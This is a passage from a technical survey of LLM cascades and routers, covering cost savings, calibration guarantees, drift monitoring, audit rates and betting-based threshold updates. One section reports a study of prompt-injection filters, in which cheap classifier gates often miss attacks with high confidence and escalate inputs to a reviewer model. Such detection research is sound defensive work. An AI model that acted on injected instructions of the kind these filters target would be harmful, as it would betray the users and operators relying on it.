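A router avoids the first term in the cost formula whenever it sends a query straight to the large model. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) compared cascades with routers on five benchmarks, using eight models, mostly from 2024. The cascades used a score computed from token probabilities to decide when to defer. The router was deliberately simple and chose a model based on an embedding of the query, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Bouchard set every threshold and trained every router on half of the data, tested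 on the other half, and repeated this over 50 random splits.

The table shows how much each method saves, relative to the cost of the most accurate single model, when it reaches 90% of that model's accuracy. The random-split column shows what an operator would save by dividing queries at random between the cheapest and the most accurate model on each benchmark. It is calculated from the accuracies and costs that Bouchard reports for those models.

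| Benchmark | Random split | Best two-model cascade | Full chain of models | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 73.7% | 59.3% | 73.7% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 29% | 74.5% | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 12% | 79.5% | 66.7% | 81.2% |
| SimpleQA (harder factual questions) | 11% | 15.1% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13% | 56.1% | 41.4% | 64.9% |

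On MMLU, accepting a lower accuracy cuts the cost by a quarter even without intelligent routing. On SimpleQA, the best cascade is barely better than splitting queries between models at random. Longer chains did worse than the best pair of models on every benchmark, and letting an optimiser choose which models to include did not help meaningfully.

Bouchard's main measure averages the improvement over random escalation across all budgets. The router beat the best cascade on this measure in four of the five benchmarks, though the two practically tied on MATH, with scores of 0.394 and 0.393. TriviaQA was the exception because its embeddings carried almost no information about which questions were hard.

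Bouchard attributes the router's lead mainly to the money it doesn't spend on the small model. In support, a cascade that used the router's own signal did worse than the ordinary cascade on four of the five benchmarks, so the router's lead did not come from better information. This explanation is probably partly right, but on SimpleQA the cheapest model costs only 2% as much as the most accurate one, so skipping it cannot account for a lead of more than 11 points. Either the best pairs on SimpleQA began with a more expensive model, or the router gained from choosing among all the models in the pool.

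The LiveCodeBench savings are also less certain than the others. The paper's first version measured them against DeepSeek-V3, which had an accuracy of 64.5%. A revised version lists GPT-oss-20B as the most accurate model, at 70.0% and about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's cost. Switching from DeepSeek-V3 to GPT-oss-20B, without a cascade, would have achieved much of the original saving.

*Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) combines routing and cascading. It first assigns each group of similar queries to a model, then uses a small classifier to check the answers. It escalates only when a group's model is cheaper than the strongest one in use, so it never runs a check that could not lower the cost.

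### How much of the possible saving real methods obtain

A cascade may save little because its score is poor or because its calibration is too cautious to make use of a good score. To distinguish these causes, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, define cascadeability as the largest share of large-model calls that any thresholds could avoid, for a given score and accuracy target. Calculating it requires the large model's answer to every document, so it can only be used to evaluate a cascade afterwards. The realization gap is the difference between this maximum and the share of calls that the system avoids.

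They tested four systems on ten document-filtering tasks. They set a target of 95% agreement with the large model and δ = 0.05, and used a tenth of each collection for calibration. Two of the systems, BARGAIN and Task Cascades, appeared in earlier sections. LOTUS also uses a smaller language model but sets its thresholds with a normal approximation, and ScaleDoc trains a small neural network on document embeddings. The table gives averages with Qwen 3.6 27B as the large model.

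| System | Large-model calls avoided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | 83.3% | 98.2% |
| Task Cascades | 79.1% | 8 of 10 (one run per task) |
| ScaleDoc | 50.7% | 85.0% |
| BARGAIN | 49.4% | 98.8% |

LOTUS and BARGAIN have nearly the same cascadeability, within two percentage points on every task, so calibration accounts for the difference in their results. On single sentences from PubMed abstracts, LOTUS avoided 91% of calls and met the target in all 100 runs. With its scores, BARGAIN could therefore have avoided at least 89%, but it avoided only 36%.

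Part of that gap comes from a difference in what the two systems guarantee, rather than from wasted caution. BARGAIN certified 95% agreement among the answers that the small model keeps, while LOTUS certified 95% agreement over all documents. A system that keeps half the documents and has a 5% error rate on those has an overall error rate of only 2.5%, so BARGAIN could not use the full 5% that LOTUS was allowed. Hou and colleagues also restricted BARGAIN to symmetric thresholds, so it needed the same confidence for "yes" as for "no".

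On a collection of 489 legal contracts, LOTUS's looser method avoided 82% of calls but met the target in only 87 of 100 runs. BARGAIN met the target in every run but avoided only 11% of calls. A tenth of the collection is 49 documents, and a binomial test needs 59 error-free answers for a 5% limit, so avoiding many calls with a firm guarantee was unlikely.

A cascade saves money only if the large-model calls it avoids would have cost more than running the small model on every document. The large model cost $0.29 per million input tokens and the small one $0.08. For long documents with one-word answers, a cascade therefore breaks even when it accepts the small model's answer about 28% of the time, before counting the cost of any labels. BARGAIN fell below this rate on the contracts and on the film scripts, where it avoided 5% of calls. LOTUS also fell below it on the film scripts, where it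 avoided 17%.

In the extreme case, Task Cascades, designing and testing the easier questions cost so much that the total was 2.9 to 12.3 times the cost of running the large model on everything. This design and testing cost is fixed, so the system makes more sense when the same filter will run on many more documents. ScaleDoc cost less than the large model on all ten tasks, but preparing the documents took so long that it was faster on only three.

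### When nearly everything has to be deferred

Under a strict error limit, the first stage of a cascade may be able to decide almost no inputs itself. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied filters for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text to make a language model misbehave. A cheap gate scores each input, then allows it, blocks it or escalates it to GPT-5.5 for review. The researchers tested three gates (Jev and two sizes of the Prompt Guard 2 classifier) on 47,611 inputs, aiming to miss at most 1% of attacks.

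| Gate | Inputs escalated | False alarms | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 91.9% | 40.6% | 3.71 s |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 92.5% | 43.7% | 3.73 s |
| Jev | 92.6% | 45.8% | 3.89 s |
| Reviewer only | 100% | – | 3.89 s |

With Jev as the gate, the cascade took as long as the reviewer alone. The cost formula predicts a shorter time, 3.79 seconds, which suggests that the escalated inputs also took the reviewer longer than average.

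Deferral failed here because the gates were often wrong with high confidence. At the default cutoff, Jev missed 65% of attacks and both versions of Prompt Guard missed more than 90%. The larger Prompt Guard assigned an average attack probability of about 1% to the attacks it missed. A rule that escalates inputs in order of uncertainty, starting with the most uncertain, reaches such cases last.

The false alarms came instead from the reviewer's cutoff, which Lan and colleagues had set so low that the reviewer missed no attacks in calibration but also flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs. Sending more inputs to this reviewer reduces misses because the reviewer blocks nearly all of them.

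The exact percentages should not be applied to ordinary traffic, because 88% of the test inputs were attacks. The researchers also took the escalation rates directly from the test results without allowing for sampling error, so a certified threshold would have required escalating even more inputs.

### Baselines for a claimed saving

The running example costs 5 units per query and has a final error of 7.8%. Whether that is good depends on the operator's other options. A claimed saving should hold up against the following alternatives when tested on queries that weren't used to design the cascade, with the cost of samples, labels and construction included.

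- Each single model, including ones the cascade doesn't use. Here the small model costs 1 unit with a 16.8% error rate, and the large one costs 10 with 7.6%. A medium model that cost 4 units and erred on 7.5% would make the cascade pointless, and CompCRC's certified cascade lost to its own middle model in just this way.
- A random split at the same cost. Sending 44% of queries to the large model at random, and the rest to the small one, also costs 5 units but gives an error rate of 12.7%. The cascade's score is responsible for the remaining 4.9 points.
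- The best two-model cascade, if the proposal has more stages.
- A simple router that sees only the query, because it never pays for an answer it throws away.
- A free rule based on how hard the query looks. On a set of synthetic arithmetic problems, Pishehvar and colleagues found that counting digits and operations predicted the small model's mistakes almost exactly as well as sampling its answers repeatedly.
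- The best decisions possible in hindsight. No deferral rule can beat the large model's accuracy by more than the share of queries that only the small model gets right. If that share is tiny, better accuracy is out of reach, and the cascade has to justify itself on cost alone.

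## Keeping the guarantee valid after launch

A certificate applies to the models, prompts and traffic used to produce the calibration set. All three can change after launch, and new queries are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration queries. In the running example, the threshold stays at 0.80, but the 4.4% bound on the small model's conditional error may not hold.

### Which changes the operator can see

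| Change | Sign visible without labels | Visible only with fresh labels |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of query arrive | The deferral rate, scores or topics shift | Whether the small model is confidently wrong on them |
| A provider updates a model | Token probabilities change on a fixed test prompt | Whether accuracy rose or fell |
| Someone edits a prompt | The operator's change log, or the same test prompt if the provider made the edit | The error rate at each score under the new prompt |
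| Users adapt to the system | More queries are repeated or reworded | Whether the answers that finally pass are right |

The deferral rate is the easiest of these to watch. With 1,000 queries a day and a usual rate of 40%, chance moves the daily figure by about 1.5 percentage points, so a day at 46% is worth investigating. But some harmful changes don't affect the rate. Suppose new customers make up a fifth of the traffic, and the small model is as confident on their queries as on everyone else's. It still keeps 60% of their queries, but 15% of the answers it keeps are wrong, compared with 3% for other customers. Conditional error rises to 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 15% = 5.4%, which exceeds the guaranteed 5% even though the deferral rate and the scores haven't changed.

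Rewording a question can have a similar effect. If each new wording of a hard question has an independent 10% chance of getting a wrong answer past the threshold, a user who tries three wordings has about a 27% chance of receiving at least one wrong answer.

Providers also change models without telling their customers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (models as served by particular providers) and recorded the probabilities of the first token returned. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers. All but three affected open-weight models, where customers might expect more stability. Endpoints averaged 0.86 changes a year, so a cascade of three such models could have two or three a year. Nobody has confirmed these changes, though two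 providers replied to the researchers without giving details.

This kind of monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but it requires token probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that works without them and costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives. Such tests can also catch a provider's edits to a hidden system prompt, as happened three times in 2025 with xAI's chatbot Grok. They detect that something changed, but not whether the small model now makes more mistakes. After an alarm, the operator still has to collect labels, and can send everything to the large model in the meantime.

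### The missing feedback

A running cascade lets the operator compare its two models without extra model calls, but only on deferred queries. When the cascade accepts the small model's answer, the large model never runs, so the operator doesn't find out whether it would have disagreed. In the example, the small model is wrong on 37.5% of the queries it defers and 3% of those it keeps, and live traffic provides evidence only about the first figure.

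Deferred queries that score just below the threshold of 0.80 give a partial warning that the small model is getting worse. In the calibration data, the small model was wrong on 10 of the 100 queries that scored between 0.75 and 0.80. If it is wrong on 20 of every 100 such queries after launch, its accepted answers just above 0.80 have probably become worse too. Mistakes made with very high confidence would still go unnoticed.

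The remedy is to audit a random sample of the accepted answers. If the observed error rate is 3%, certifying that the true rate is at most 5% takes about 340 audited answers. A service that receives 1,000 queries a day and accepts 4,200 answers a week would need to audit about 8% of its accepted answers for a weekly check, less than 2% for a monthly check, and 57% for a daily check.

The cost of auditing depends on whether the large model or a person does it. If a large-model call costs one cent, the cascade saves about $35 a week, and 340 audits by the large model cost $3.40. The same number of human audits at a dollar each would cost $340, nearly ten times what the cascade saves. However, audits by the large model only measure agreement with that model, so they can't justify a guarantee about true errors.

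### How B-PAC moves the threshold

*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* uses audits to update the threshold after every query. Its method, B-PAC (the B stands for betting), is related to PAC Reasoning but works online and starts without a calibration set. At first, the system sends every query to the thinking model. It then handles each query as follows:

1. The non-thinking model answers, and the system computes its uncertainty U.
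2. If U is at or above the current threshold, the thinking model answers instead. If U is below it, the thinking model still runs with probability ρ, as an audit, and the user gets its answer.
3. If the thinking model ran, the system records the loss ℓ of the quick answer compared with the thinking model's.
4. The system updates its evidence about every candidate threshold and chooses the threshold for the next query.

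Audited queries have to stand in for accepted queries that nobody checked. If the system audits one in twenty, each loss it finds counts twenty times. This is inverse-probability weighting. For a candidate threshold u, the estimated loss on a query is

Z(u) = (1 − ρ) · ℓ / π if the thinking model ran and U < u, and 0 otherwise,

where π is the probability that the thinking model would run on that query. It is 1 for a deferred query and ρ for an accepted one. The factor 1 − ρ is there because an audit also corrects the error it finds. (If the audit rate varies over time, this factor uses the lowest rate.)

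In the running example, the small model alone is wrong on 12 of the 600 answers it keeps. A 5% audit finds 0.6 of these errors on average, and weighting each by 20 gives an average estimate of 12. The estimate is right on average but very noisy, since the audit has a 54% chance of finding none of the errors.

The evidence comes from a betting game like BARGAIN's, with one gambler for each candidate threshold. Each gambler bets that the risk at that threshold is within the limit ε, and each query multiplies the gambler's money by

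1 + λ(ε − Z(u)),

where λ is the gambler's stake. The system uses the loosest threshold for which that gambler, and the gamblers for all stricter thresholds, currently have at least 1/δ dollars. If one of them falls below that amount, the threshold tightens.

The main theorem states that, for independent queries from one fixed distribution,

P(risk ≤ ε at every time t) ≥ 1 − δ.

The proof follows the one for fixed-sequence testing. The system can go over the limit only if the gambler for the first bad threshold has reached 1/δ dollars at some point. As in BARGAIN's game, this happens with probability at most δ, however long the system runs and however often the threshold moves.

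### Choosing the audit rate

A low audit rate saves money, but the gambler's winnings grow more slowly because each audited error counts for more and the gambler has to bet less to avoid going broke after one. The table assumes a 5% limit, δ = 0.05 and the largest stake that B-PAC allows, which leaves the gambler with a tenth of the money after an audited error. The costs use the prices in the running example, where the cascade saves 5,000 units per 1,000 queries.

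| Audit rate | Queries without a recorded loss needed to reach $20 | Audit cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 6,600 | 60 units |
| 5% | about 1,260 | 300 units |
| 20% | about 265 | 1,200 units |

For a service with 1,000 queries a day, an audit rate of 5% looks reasonable. A good threshold could pass in a little over a day, and the audits would use up 6% of the saving. The B-PAC experiments used an audit rate of 70% for the first 200 queries, to find a good threshold quickly, and 5% after that.

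Those experiments used two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, with a limit of 8% and δ = 0.1 in most cases. On a stream of mostly open-ended instructions, the thinking model ran on 19% of queries, but the system saved only 41% of tokens because the quick answers were almost 40% as long as the thinking model's. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, the thinking model ran on 47% of queries and the system saved 22% of tokens. A simpler method that counted unaudited answers as correct exceeded the limit. Another, which replaced the betting game with Hoeffding's inequality, sent nearly every query to the thinking model.

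The tests with checkable answers included only questions that the thinking model had got right, so every disagreement with it was an error by the quick model. A live service can't filter its traffic this way, so the operator should set the limit on the rate of disagreement rather than on errors, unless someone supplies true answers.

### When the traffic really changes

The main theorem assumes that traffic does not change, an assumption that fails after launch. A second theorem covers arbitrary streams but gives a weaker guarantee. It bounds the average risk that the current threshold would have had over all queries so far, weighted by the gambler's stakes. With equal stakes, 10,000 queries at a risk of 1% followed by 1,000 at 20% average 2.7%. This average is within a 5% limit, although the current risk is four times the limit.

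The second theorem also requires more evidence. If 1,001 candidate thresholds share δ = 0.1 equally, each gambler needs $10,010 instead of $10. The experiments on changing traffic used the ordinary rule, so neither theorem covers them. The researchers recommend that rule anyway because it worked in their tests. On a stream that became harder, the offline method's error rate exceeded a 5% limit, while B-PAC's stayed within it. But they measured error as a running average since the first query, which can hide a period of high error just after a change.

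Money won while errors were rare also slows the response when they become more common. If the gambler has $10 million and needs only $20 to keep the current threshold, the threshold won't tighten until audits have found at least six errors. At a 5% audit rate, this takes about 120 errors, nearly all of which reach users. An operator who learns of a model update or a new group of customers should therefore restart the game instead of waiting for the old winnings to run out.

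### Adapting without a finite-sample guarantee

Adaptive conformal inference, a method from 2021, makes a small correction after every query. To hold accepted-error risk near α, it raises the acceptance threshold by γ(1 − α) after an accepted error and lowers it by γα otherwise. If the threshold never hits the end of its range, then after T queries

average error = α + (final threshold − starting threshold) / (γT).

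The last term shrinks as T grows, so the long-run average approaches α however the traffic changes. But with γ = 0.01 and scores between 0 and 1, the average over the first 1,000 queries could still be 10 percentage points above α. The method also requires feedback on which accepted answers were wrong, so a cascade would need audits.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared fixed and adaptive thresholds on models that answer or abstain. When the data changed gradually, the fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 settings and the adaptive one in 1 of 25. When the model moved to a different dataset, both exceeded a 10% limit on conditional error in 14 of 16 cases. The update rule printed in the paper has the wrong sign, so it lowers the acceptance threshold after an error. If the experiments used that rule, they are weak evidence for or against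 the method.

The second test would have been hard for any method because the models were wrong 40% to 84% of the time on the new datasets. Even a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would have to remove a third of all answers to bring a 40% error rate down to 10%. A monitor that received the right answer to every query, including those on which the model had abstained, met the limit in all 16 cases by abstaining whenever it lacked evidence. Kotte proves that labels on answered queries alone cannot support such a guarantee under arbitrary change. A cascade has the opposite gap because deferral provides feedback only on deferred queries, so random audits are needed to provide feedback on the others.

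*Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) uses no labels after launch. Its early-exit network tries different thresholds in service and favours those that earn the highest reward, which is confidence multiplied by a reliability score, minus a penalty for each layer used. It ran 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast as the full network and lost less than 2% in performance. But the reliability score is learned from training data, so if new inputs make it wrong, the system will optimise the wrong quantity and have no labels to correct it.

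### Cascades that learn while they run

Some cascades change as they run. In Wu and colleagues' Inter-Cascade, when the strong model answers a deferred query, it also writes a strategy containing the question, its answer and general advice for similar problems. The system stores these strategies and adds the two most relevant ones to the weak model's prompt for each new query, without changing the weak model's parameters.

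The table compares Inter-Cascade with an ordinary cascade that used the same thresholds. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both long outdated.

| Benchmark | Queries sent to the strong model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic (school mathematics) | 59.4% → 30.8% | 66.0% → 70.4% |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 49.3% → 23.7% | 65.2% → 71.6% |
| GSM-Plus (school mathematics) | 46.3% → 32.4% | 52.8% → 58.3% |
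| NASA-History (factual questions) | 26.7% → 22.5% | 71.9% → 72.6% |

The bill fell by 16% to 52%, even though the weak model processed more than twice as many tokens. The method suits the mathematics sets because they contain many variants of the same problems. Gains were small on NASA-History, which has few such variants.

Wu and colleagues set the thresholds before any strategies existed and did not change them afterward. They prove that the error bound improves if strategies reduce the number of wrong answers among those accepted, but strategies may not do this. On MetaMath, the reported figures imply that the weak model's conditional error fell from 43.8% to 29.2%, so the operator could probably have loosened the threshold and saved more. On NASA-History, it stayed at about 24.5%, above the 20% limit, which is unsurprising because the test for that limit had a confidence level of only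 30%. Without fresh labels, an operator could not tell these two cases apart.

Extra text in the prompt can also reduce accuracy. Supplying similar questions and answers without the general advice lowered the weak model's accuracy on NASA-History from 65% to 28%. Some stored strategies may be wrong, because the system keeps any that the strong model is confident about.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) points out that when a model trains while in use, a test calibrated on its old scores does not carry over to the updated ones. The paper's test places each bet using only information available before that round, so it can continue through updates. A simpler approach is to release the collection of strategies in versions. For each version, the operator freezes the collection, runs the weak model with it on fresh labelled queries, sets a new threshold and holds back later strategies until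 the next release. The calibration queries must exclude any that the strong model has already solved for the collection, or the answers will appear in the weak model's prompt.

### Groups that an average hides

Like separate limits for each stage, a limit that holds within every group of queries still holds when the mix of traffic changes. It also protects groups that an overall limit can leave badly served, such as the patients with a rare condition in the triage example.

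Huang and colleagues tested their separate thresholds for groups, such as school subjects and difficulty levels, against a single threshold for all groups. They used the same Qwen3 models as B-PAC and set δ = 0.05. The error gap measures how far error rates within groups exceed the limit.

| Dataset and limit | Error gap, one threshold | Tokens saved, one threshold | Tokens saved, one per group |
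|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 5% | 1.0 points | 56.9% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic, 8% | 10.3 points | 27.7% | 10.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science), 15% | 0.3 points | 8.7% | 13.8% |

Group thresholds reduced the gap to zero on all three datasets. On ZebraLogic, a single threshold kept the overall loss at 6.0%, well within the limit, but the loss on the largest puzzles was far above it. Protecting those puzzles with group thresholds reduced the token savings by more than half. With an uncertainty score from a trained router instead, the same protection barely reduced the savings, from 34.5% of tokens with one threshold to 34.3% with several.

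The saving rose on GPQA because easier groups could use looser thresholds. Huang and colleagues prove that the best possible grouping never reduces the saving, but a hospital can't choose its patient groups to maximize the saving, and limits on fixed groups can reduce it. Suppose the small model answers every query, with no loss on half of them and a 10% loss on the other half. A 5% limit on the average loss allows this, but a 5% limit for each group forces the small model to defer some queries in the harder half.

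If no group labels exist, the method can cluster queries by uncertainty score. This protects the queries the model is least sure about, but not necessarily patients with a particular disease, who may be spread across all the clusters.

Calibrating every group separately can take many labels. Suppose a service has 20 groups of equal size, the small model answers 60% of the queries in each without deferring, and its observed conditional error is 3%. Certifying a 5% limit takes 340 accepted answers per group, or about 570 labelled queries. The whole service then needs more than 11,000 labelled queries, compared with about 570 for a single threshold. The operator can cover rare groups with fewer labels by sampling within each group instead of labelling random traffic until enough queries from those groups appear.

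The confidence level applies to each group separately. With 20 groups and δ = 0.05, up to one group on average can exceed its error limit. If δ is split evenly among the groups, each group needs at least 117 error-free answers to establish a 5% limit, up from 59. The experiments used a normal approximation for the margin, which is least reliable in small groups, so an exact bound is better there.

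The B-PAC paper suggests running a separate betting game for each segment of traffic, such as mathematics or creative writing. Each threshold would then follow changes in its own segment, but the thresholds for small segments would respond slowly. At a 5% audit rate, a segment with 50 queries a day would need about 25 days without a recorded loss before its gambler could reach $20.
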